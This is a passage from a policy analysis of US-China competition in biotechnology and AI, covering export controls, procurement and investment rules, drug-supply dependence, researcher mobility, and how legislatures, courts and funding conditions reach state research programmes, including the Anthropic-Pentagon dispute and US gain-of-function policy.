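The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, argued in its *USCBC Comment on Biotechnology Export Controls* (2025) that the rule would fail because buyers had other suppliers. It cited one Chinese firm offering a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another offering one with 38. These channel counts show that China can build machines above the American threshold, but not whether they are as accurate or reliable as American ones. Foreign makers of mass spectrometers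 with factories in Singapore, Britain and the EU could also sell to China without an American licence.

There appears to be no published estimate of how much these controls, or the Australia Group's, have slowed Chinese research. The most direct evidence comes from Cytek Biosciences, a Californian maker of spectral flow cytometers. The company told shareholders that the export restrictions, tariffs, cuts to American research funding and lower spending by drug companies had all contributed to a difficult first half of 2025 (Cytek Biosciences, 2026). Its revenue still rose by 1 per cent that year, to $201.5 million, and its strongest growth in the third quarter was in the Asia-Pacific region, including China. But the company did not report China separately from the rest of the region, or controlled instruments separately from uncontrolled ones, so its Chinese sales of the controlled models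 could still have fallen.

The South China Morning Post's *Scientists in China ‘struggle to get instruments because of US export controls’* describes a study that found that Chinese laboratories were having increasing difficulty buying controlled instruments. The study covers scientific instruments in general and does not measure how much research the shortages delayed.

Washington can also target a state's own laboratories by name. In December 2021 it put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List, its export blacklist, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This is the American measure aimed most directly at state-run biotechnology, but the institutes can still buy Chinese instruments or ask another Chinese laboratory to buy for them.

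Some members of Congress want to go further. Reuters' *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls* (2025) reports on bills that would require a licence to export synthetic DNA sequences in digital form. The sequences are small files that anyone can copy, so enforcement would probably run into the same problems as the old controls on encryption software.

### Rules on what America buys, funds and shares

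Most recent American measures restrict Americans' own purchases, investments and data.

| Measure | What it limits | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Federal purchases from listed biotechnology firms, and federal contracts, grants and loans for work that uses them | Law since December 2025; the first list is due by 18 December 2026 |
| Bulk Sensitive Data Rule | Transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to China and five other countries | In force since April 2025 |
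| Outbound investment rule | American investment in Chinese biotechnology firms | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA) | Licensing deals with Chinese firms, which the government would screen | Senate bill introduced in August 2026 |

The BIOSECURE Act bars federal agencies from buying a listed company's sequencers and bars federal contractors from using them on government work. Contractors can still use a listed supplier for their private customers. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026) notes that earlier drafts named particular Chinese firms, while the final law lets the White House budget office choose which companies to list.

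The Act will also take effect slowly. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) calculates that the bans could start as late as the second half of 2028 and that existing contracts could continue until about 2033. Chinese firms are already adapting. Van der Kley's *The final BIOSECURE Act* reports that some are selling their overseas businesses and that Complete Genomics, a sequencing company with Chinese ties, has set up a factory in California.

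These rules protect the United States more than they restrict China. They make the American government less dependent on Chinese companies and less likely to give them sensitive data. But a Chinese company that loses a federal customer keeps its machines, staff and knowledge, and can still sell to Chinese hospitals or laboratories. The rules do not constrain what a Chinese state laboratory can do.

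The data rule does deprive Chinese developers of a source of training data. It bans transfers of some kinds of genetic data on as few as 100 Americans, even if the sender has removed their names. But China has collected vast amounts of genetic data of its own.

### Where denying capital might bite

Washington could most plausibly deny Chinese biotechnology companies money. The Treasury's proposal would ban many American investments in them. Barrie (2026) explains in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* that it would affect the popular "NewCo" model, in which investors finance a new company to develop a Chinese firm's drug. But the proposal exempts licensing deals, in which a Western company pays for the right to develop and sell a Chinese drug. Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that the exemption relieved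 drug companies' deal-makers.

The exemption leaves Chinese firms a very large source of money. Legal 500 values their 2025 licensing deals at about $136 billion. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China's State Support and Pricing Practices in the Biotechnology Sector* (2026) values their 2024 deals with Western firms at $41.5 billion. The two figures may count different deals. Headline values also usually include payments that depend on a drug's later success, so Chinese firms receive much less upfront.

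BINSA could close part of this gap. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the Senate (Bergeson, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*, 2026), and House committee chairman John Moolenaar also wants Congress to pass it (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026).

Limits on licensing would hurt young private companies most. Nearly three quarters of the 60 licensing deals between American and Chinese firms in 2025 involved drugs that had not passed the first phase of human trials. A start-up at that stage usually has nothing to sell and may not survive without a partner. Beijing could replace the partner's money, though perhaps not its experience of running large trials and getting drugs approved abroad. A military laboratory with a government budget doesn't need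 a partner for either. Denying capital could therefore shrink the industry from which the Chinese state draws ideas and staff, but it would barely affect a project that the state already funds.

### American dependence on China

The United States depends on China for many basic drug ingredients. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies told a US government commission that nearly 41 per cent of the key starting materials for American-approved drug ingredients come only from China. Drugmakers that move later production steps to India often still buy these materials from Chinese firms. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says China controls the raw or starting materials for 94 per cent of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 74 per cent of heparin, which prevents blood clots. The dependence extends to treatments for anthrax and plague, which the United States would need after a biological attack.

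Fluegel considers vitamins, amino acids and similar additives China's greatest source of short-term leverage in biomanufacturing. Western manufacturers need them to feed the cells they grow, and many important additives have no US producer.

These ingredients are a different kind of chokepoint from EUV machines because chemists in many countries know how to make them. China leads largely because its factories are bigger and cheaper. A government willing to pay higher prices could rebuild production elsewhere within years, but patients who need an antibiotic can't wait that long. Stockpiles could cover part of the gap, but a reserve that Washington set up in 2020 was meant to cover only 26 essential medicines. In a short crisis, China could therefore do more harm by withholding drug ingredients than the United States could by withholding laboratory instruments.

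American companies also rely on Chinese contractors for research and manufacturing. In a 2024 survey of 124 drug and biotechnology companies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body, 79 per cent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturing contractor. The figure does not show how much of their work takes place in China, since one small contract is enough to count. But just over half said that moving production of a drug already on sale to another contractor could take two to eight years.

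This dependence is mutual. WuXi AppTec, one of the largest contractors, gets about two thirds of its revenue from American customers and would lose that revenue if Beijing ordered it to stop serving them.

### A limit set by the courts

In June 2026 the US Department of War added WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies, which bars the company from the department's contracts. Being on the list is also one route to a BIOSECURE listing. The department explained its decision in one sentence, saying the company was indirectly owned by the Chinese state and had indirect ties to the armed forces.

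WuXi AppTec sued, and on 7 August a federal court blocked the listing until it could decide the case. According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the department had justified the listing partly by citing a 5.32 per cent stake held by a state-linked aviation fund. That figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi AppTec; the fund owned about 0.001 per cent of the company. The department also relied on government approvals for research studies, but the approvals mentioned the company only as an outside laboratory.

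A court can therefore require the US government to prove that a state directs a company, which is difficult when the links are indirect. The Chinese government would be much less likely to face such a challenge from a foreign firm in Chinese courts. The ruling protects the company only temporarily. The department removed it from its list in November but may list it again with better evidence, and the budget office can separately add it to the BIOSECURE list.

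The listing had an effect even though the court blocked it within two months. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts or moved work to competitors within weeks, long before any BIOSECURE ban could apply. For a company that depends on foreign customers, the threat of a ban may matter almost as much as the ban, but a state laboratory has no such customers to lose.

### The Commission's case and industry's objections

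The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, makes the best-known case for action. It warns that China could gain a permanent lead in biotechnology, with consequences for warfare. It also fears that China could develop life-saving treatments first and use other countries' need for them as leverage. Much of its programme aims to build up the American industry. The commission's *An action plan for American security and prosperity* (2025) first recommends a national coordination office for biotechnology, then proposes simpler regulation and help for companies that want to produce at scale.

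Industry's main objection is to controls that the United States imposes alone. Like Huang on chips, the US-China Business Council argues that such controls backfire by helping Chinese competitors. In its member survey, 43 per cent of companies said that export controls had affected them, and 48 per cent of those (about a fifth of all respondents) had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The survey covers export controls of every kind, and the council's members profit from sales to China. Still, the council's argument is convincing for flow cytometers, because Chinese firms make them. It is weaker for affinity resins, where Western firms are far ahead and an allied ban would leave few alternatives.

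The Commission reports that American firms think they would need at least eight years to replace WuXi AppTec's services. Supporters of restrictions can treat this as a reason to start at once, while drug companies can treat it as a reason not to make them switch quickly. The BIOSECURE Act's long transition partly satisfies both sides, but it also leaves the United States dependent on Chinese contractors well into the 2030s.

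### How far the chip argument carries over

Affinity resins, and to some extent pharmaceutical-grade bioreactors, are the closest equivalents to advanced chips in biotechnology, because a few allied firms make them and China could not quickly replace them even with ample funding. If the United States, Germany and other suppliers withheld them together, they could probably slow China's antibody-drug industry and raise its costs for a few years. Chinese patients would be among the first to suffer, and China could retaliate by withholding antibiotic ingredients and vitamins.

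The chip argument does not apply to a state's priority biotechnology project. A biological laboratory can be small, so it needs far less of any controlled input than a national drug industry, and China could supply the laboratory from existing stocks or domestic products.

AI could make laboratory instruments more important. If the best biological models came to depend on new measurements that only a few machines could make, controls on those machines would work more like chip controls. But the controls would have to be in place before China could make the machines itself. By March 2025, two months after the United States set its export-control threshold for cytometers, two Chinese firms were already offering instruments above it.

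## How far talent decides the outcome

AI developers and small biological laboratories both need skilled staff, though the laboratories can manage without most controlled equipment. Some analysts conclude that a country with enough good researchers can overcome any shortage of hardware. Others reply that researchers can do little without chips and may leave for a country that has more chips.

### What money did not buy in weapons laboratories

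Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the most detailed case that skill is the main barrier to building bioweapons. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she concludes that weapons programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent.

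Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this largely to tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from colleagues and which documents don't fully convey. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract for growing viruses. He succeeded there but failed when he got home, perhaps because the water was different.

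Vector, a Soviet virus laboratory founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk. The virologists still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans, who had started from nothing, told Ouagrham-Gormley they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. These figures are recollections of when people felt ready, so they only roughly measure how long the learning took.

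A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia, yet took five years to produce it. Ouagrham-Gormley explains in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions took three years of further experiments.

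Some of this knowledge exists only in a team that has worked together for years, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that at some institutes this policy preserved the shared expertise that was most dangerous.

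Secrecy makes learning harder. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues, in an earlier article with the same title as the book, that covert programmes suffer most because they restrict the spread of knowledge among their own staff. Managers compartmentalise work to avoid detection, so people who could solve each other's problems never meet. Hierarchy can do similar damage. Lynn Eden, introducing reviews of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), describes how rigid planning and political interference led Soviet staff to focus on following procedure and even to fake results. The American programme had different problems, including repeated reorganisations and low priority.

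Despite these obstacles, the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, as Eden notes. Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the Soviet and American programmes as successes, and even those as limited. Her standard is strict, since it excludes Iraq, which had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents by 1991. Her evidence shows that a lack of skill can delay a well-funded programme by many years, but a state that persists may still acquire a dangerous weapon.

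She thinks export controls can still be useful even though skill matters. A covert programme that has to buy from several suppliers may end up with incompatible equipment. Its staff then have to do extra research to make it work, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. By this argument, a control on goods causes more delay when the buyer is short of skilled people.

### What carries over to a secret AI project

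A secret AI laboratory would face some of the same difficulties. If its managers separated the team preparing training data from the team running the chips, neither could easily find out why a training run failed. The laboratory would also have trouble recruiting researchers who want to publish. Training a large model involves judgements that are hard to write down, such as which small experiments to trust and whether to stop a run that looks unstable.

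Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is somewhat like moving a process to the Soviet bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk, because in both cases engineers have to adapt instructions written for different equipment. Chips may be of little use without experienced staff, and poor management may be one reason many of China's AI chips reportedly sat unused in 2025.

But AI development differs from bioweapons work in important ways. Bacteria vary with the water, the season and the person handling them, but software copies exactly, so an engineer who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights its developer had. Many AI experiments give results within hours or days, so a new team can make and correct mistakes much faster than Vector's virologists could. Researchers have also published many of the basic methods.

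But developers now publish less about their best models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Several leading companies also don't disclose the sizes of their models and training datasets. A secret project could start from a strong open-weight model, but its researchers would have to work out more for themselves to build a better one.

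The most important difference between state AI and bioweapons projects may be that an AI project can recruit people with the right skills. Vector had to retrain its recruits because civilian laboratories did not use some of the techniques needed for biological weapons. Moonshot and DeepSeek already employ people who train large models every day. A government could gain years by taking over an entire team, but it could lose some of that advantage by splitting the team up or cutting it off from colleagues elsewhere.

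### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

The best-known evidence on Chinese AI talent comes from Zegart and Johnston (2025), two scholars at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

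| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Most of those who had been to the United States did not stay long. Of the 49 in the first study, 31 had an American affiliation for only one year, and nine had one for five years or more. Six of those nine had since left. The update found that how long researchers had been there did not predict whether they remained.

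Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can train researchers of this quality largely by itself, and the data support this. Their evidence is much weaker on whether the United States fails to keep the people it trains, because they looked only at researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay, and 50 of the 100 who leave join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that all 50 had returned to China, although the United States had kept 90 per cent of the group.

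The catalogue's records may also mix up people who share a name. The American affiliations in the first study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell company, all surprising employers for language-model engineers. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, while published accounts place his education and career in China. If such mistakes are common, even more of the authors may have been trained entirely in China, but the figures on citations and returns from America are less reliable.

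Another weakness of the citation figures is that they compare DeepSeek's core team with everyone listed on a 2024 OpenAI paper. The study argues that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI group, but the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

The update found that all 31 members of this core group were credited on all seven papers. If shared knowledge matters in AI as it did at Stepnogorsk, that continuity may be worth more to DeepSeek than any single hire. But a paper can credit people who have since left, so the figure does not prove that the team is still together.

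### Where researchers train and settle

Studies of wider groups give a different impression of American retention. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, tracked authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share of top researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. In 2022, 47 per cent of the top researchers had taken their first degree in China.

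The United States can keep most of the Chinese researchers who come and still lose ground, because China trains more people and a growing number of them never leave.

The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. The chart behind this claim shows net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, which can fall much faster than arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive and 800 leave, the net gain is 200. If arrivals then drop by 5 per cent to 950 and departures rise to 928, the net gain falls by 89 per cent to 22.

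The net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, so the 2025 figure would mean about 312 people a year. Britain had the next largest net inflow in 2025, at about 5 a month. The United States had about 220,500 of the AI authors and inventors in the data, more than four times as many as India, which came second. One year of low net inflow does little harm to a stock that large, but several years of it would matter.

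The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent outside China, so they are a poor guide to whether Chinese researchers are going home. American visa policy may partly explain the fall, but the figures do not separate its effect from those of hiring, pay or departures for other reasons.

Biotechnology lacks a well-known equivalent of the DeepSeek study. The AI Index lists healthcare and bioinformatics among the most common specialties of AI researchers, but it does not report the movements of these specialists separately. Some prominent scientists have returned to China, such as Wang Xiaodong, a biochemist who made his career in Texas before moving to Beijing and co-founding the drug company BeiGene, but these examples don't show how many others stayed abroad. Since laboratory skills are harder to copy than software, the movement of people could well matter more in biotechnology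 than in AI.

### Rules that act on people

Governments try to control knowledge by restricting who may learn it, who may enter the country and who may leave. These rules mostly constrain people and employers at home.

American law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A chip company in California may need a licence before letting a Chinese engineer read certain design files. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so it does not restrict most academic AI research. It binds the American employer, who may choose another candidate instead of waiting for a licence. It affects a laboratory in Beijing only later, if the engineer goes home having learned less. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an extreme case because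 at first it covered even the company's own foreign staff.

Other governments face the same problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts dozens of cases in which people passed on knowledge that helped a state's missile programme. One case, involving hypersonic cruise missiles, ended in an expulsion from Norway.

Since October 2022, American chip rules have also required US citizens and permanent residents, including those abroad, to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. This requirement affects Chinese production more directly than the deemed-export rule does, because a factory can lose experienced staff immediately. However, the remaining staff keep what those colleagues have already taught them.

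Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it says support China's military. In September 2025 Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Over a three-year visa, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. A leading AI company can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but many universities and start-ups can't.

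A visa ban can keep a foreign state's researchers from learning American methods, but it also leaves them available to work for that state. If the United States had excluded the 100 researchers in Carnegie's sample, it would have lost the 87 who stayed to keep its knowledge from, at most, the 13 who did not. According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston warn that limits on Chinese students could speed up China's own training and reduce American influence. Narrow limits on people from military laboratories are easier to defend, because those people are more likely to take what they learn back to a state programme.

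China's Thousand Talents Plan, launched in 2008, offered scientists abroad high pay, research money and help with housing. Such programmes can weaken a rival's controls by bringing in knowledge that the state could not get by buying equipment. They are limited mainly because each recruit brings only their own skills, so a state that wants a working production process may have to hire much of a team.

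Attempts to stop China's recruitment of scientists can have the opposite effect. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and academics accused of hiding Chinese ties, but several prosecutions of academics collapsed. The campaign may have deterred some people from secretly working for China, but it also gave innocent scientists of Chinese origin a reason to leave the United States.

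Press reports in 2025 said that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek had held some employees' passports. A state can use such limits to keep its talent and its secrets; the West learned how large the Soviet biological programme was when a senior scientist from the programme defected. But researchers who can't travel miss conferences and informal contact with colleagues. Exit limits also work against recruitment, because Chinese scientists abroad may hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again.

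### What Chinese laboratories did when chips were scarce

DeepSeek's own papers are the best evidence that skilled people can make up for some missing hardware. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. It also compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. DeepSeek reported that training cost 42.5 per cent less than for its previous model and that this record needed 93.3 per cent less memory. The memory saving lets a company serve more users with the same chips, which is especially useful if it is short of advanced ones.

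The same evidence shows the limits of skill, because DeepSeek's efficient engineers also had a good deal of hardware to learn on. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips, which is the source of the claim that the model cost only $6 million. As Zegart and Johnston point out, the $6 million covers only the final training run, and experts put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars.

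A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a laboratory's research output is:

output = T^a × C^(1 − a)

T is the number of equally skilled researchers, C is compute, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of talent. If compute falls by a factor of k, the laboratory needs k^((1 − a)/a) times as many researchers to maintain its output. The weights below are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate for frontier AI. The last column uses the 16-fold gap that 80,000 Hours reports between American and Chinese computing power.

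| Weight of talent (a) | Researchers needed with half the compute | Researchers needed with a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3 times as many | 3.3 times as many |
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | 16 times as many |
| 0.3 | 5 times as many | 645 times as many |

A populous country with good universities could plausibly offset much of a chip shortage if talent has a high weight in the model, but no realistic number of researchers would be enough if the weight is low. The model also assumes that an extra researcher always adds something, which may be false when existing researchers are already waiting for chips.

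Chinese companies seem to have needed both talent and chips. They rented clusters in Malaysia and paid triple the old price for H200 servers, which they would hardly have done if clever engineering had made more chips unnecessary. Their researchers also contributed, since their best models stayed only about half a year behind American ones.

There is little sign that the shortage has driven Chinese talent abroad. In the 2026 update, about 70 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country had ended up in China. This is weak evidence, because people who left Chinese AI altogether would not appear in the sample, and a cumulative list of authors keeps growing even if many of them resign. The fall in America's net inflow is not a sign of an exodus from China either, though Zeki's data would probably miss part of one.

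In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire argues that DeepSeek's April 2026 model shows the American lead is holding and export controls are working. Zegart and Johnston think the controls may slow China but will not stop it. Both views can be right if China has enough talent to stay close behind the United States but too few chips to overtake it.

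Researchers may be harder to redirect to a state-directed project than hardware. A government that can order a company to hand over its chips still can't force the company's researchers to have good ideas, and it could lose the team it wanted by moving them to a closed laboratory. It might do better to leave the researchers in their company and give that company money and chips, though the project would then be harder to hide.

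## Whether public oversight reaches a state's own programmes

When outsiders can see a state project, they have some chance of holding it to rules. They can do this in at least seven ways, and secrecy weakens all of them.

| Means of oversight | What it needs in order to work | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and budgets | Members who understand the spending and are willing to cut it | Only a few members see the figures, and they can rarely consult outside experts |
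| Courts | Someone with the right to sue, and evidence | Victims may not know they have a case, and the government can withhold evidence |
| Inspectors | Access to the site and a superior outside the programme | Their reports stay classified, so the public cannot press for changes |
| Funding conditions | A recipient that needs the money | The government can pay for the work from another budget |
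| Press and whistleblowers | Sources who know of a problem and can speak safely | Fewer people know, and talking may be a crime |
| Scientific bodies | Published methods and results | They have nothing to judge |
| Refusal by contractors and staff | Knowledge of how others will use the work, and other customers or jobs | People may not know what their part is for |

During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in American military contracts. In 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and Truman did so without learning that the plant would make plutonium for the atomic bomb.

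Even an order from the head of government may not reach a secret programme. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxin weapons in early 1970, but a CIA official kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The agency found it in 1975, and a Senate committee then held public hearings.

### American pathogen research

In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives microbes new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The order is a good test of funding conditions because the federal government pays for much of the country's work on dangerous microbes and does some of it in its own laboratories.

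The government halted projects quickly but was slow to write the rules for deciding which could continue.

| What the order required | Deadline | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend dangerous projects | At once | Flagged projects still on hold |
| Replace the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Guidance for grant recipients issued on 13 November 2026 |
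| Replace the policy on risky pathogen research | 2 September 2025 | New policy issued on 20 July 2026, with agency guidance still awaited |
| Plan for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | No binding rule; a working group was to explore options |

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, says in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it will keep flagged projects paused until it has set its own requirements. According to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the pause covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

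*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another. The shorter period ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance.

The screening rules were late too. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the August 2025 deadline passed without new guidance, which left the status of the old standards unclear. NIH finally issued guidance that gives federally funded researchers until July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the new policy, and until October 2027 to do the same for DNA-making machines.

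Many AI laws exempt military work, but the July 2026 pathogen policy covers every federal agency that conducts or funds life-science research, including research in government-owned laboratories. An Army laboratory, like a university, therefore may not use federal money for work likely to make a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or better able to resist drugs, if the result could seriously damage society. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A group of scientists had warned against creating them in a 2024 article in *Science*.

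The policy is weaker when the state checks its own work. The agencies that propose borderline projects will also set up the body of officials and experts that judges them. This body should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 if a department head calls the research "critical to national security". It must publish a yearly report but leave out anything that might compromise national security, so the public will probably learn least about military projects.

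Agencies can withdraw a university's funding and refuse it life-science grants for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false statements about compliance could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A university technician could therefore have a financial reason to report a violation, but an Army technician could not use the law against the Army.

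The press can also get information from accident reports. According to NIH (2026), anyone can request the reports that institutions file under its current biosafety rules. However, the rules apply to institutions that NIH supports, and freedom-of-information law lets the government withhold classified documents.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of reviewing borderline projects case by case, because no lists could cover everything that research might produce. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

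Funding conditions also give a government power it can misuse. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025 as part of much wider cuts, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the terminations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Courts could intervene because the universities knew what they had lost and could sue.

Funding conditions work badly on another state's laboratory. NIH money had reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, but the institute did not hand over laboratory records that NIH requested. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, which also ended the only contract under which American officials could ask for the records.

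### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

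The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work. The dispute was separate from the June 2026 directive on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them.

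On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

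Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public and gave two courts a reason to examine the government's response, but neither case was about whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are acceptable. The refusal also did not prevent either use, because the Pentagon can buy from another developer or train its own model. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change the directive.

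There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters elect the government and not Anthropic's managers. The argument is most convincing where Congress has set clear limits on the military, but Congress has set few on autonomous weapons.

If the appeals ruling stands, fewer civilian safeguards may reach military AI through suppliers. A company that insists on limits could lose its own contract and its sales to other firms for use in Pentagon work. Most companies would find it safer to accept the government's terms.

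### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that he presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

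The accord covers companies, not government laboratories, and Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it. An auditor might still find a fault in a model that the armed forces also use. A law could give an inspector access to both companies and government laboratories, and let courts enforce the duties it set, whoever was president.

### He Jiankui and China's biomedical rules

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. *MIT Technology Review* had just revealed the project, drawing partly on documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the work, and the online edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, deleted an article that had praised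 the work.

Provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

China had banned such work since 2003, but in ministry rules with weak penalties. After the case the government wrote much stronger ones:

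- A 2021 amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos, with up to seven years in prison.
- National rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover all sensitive science, including some highly autonomous AI systems.
- A State Council regulation on new biomedical technologies took effect on 1 May 2026. Hospitals must register clinical research with the national health authorities and get approval before they offer a new technology as treatment.

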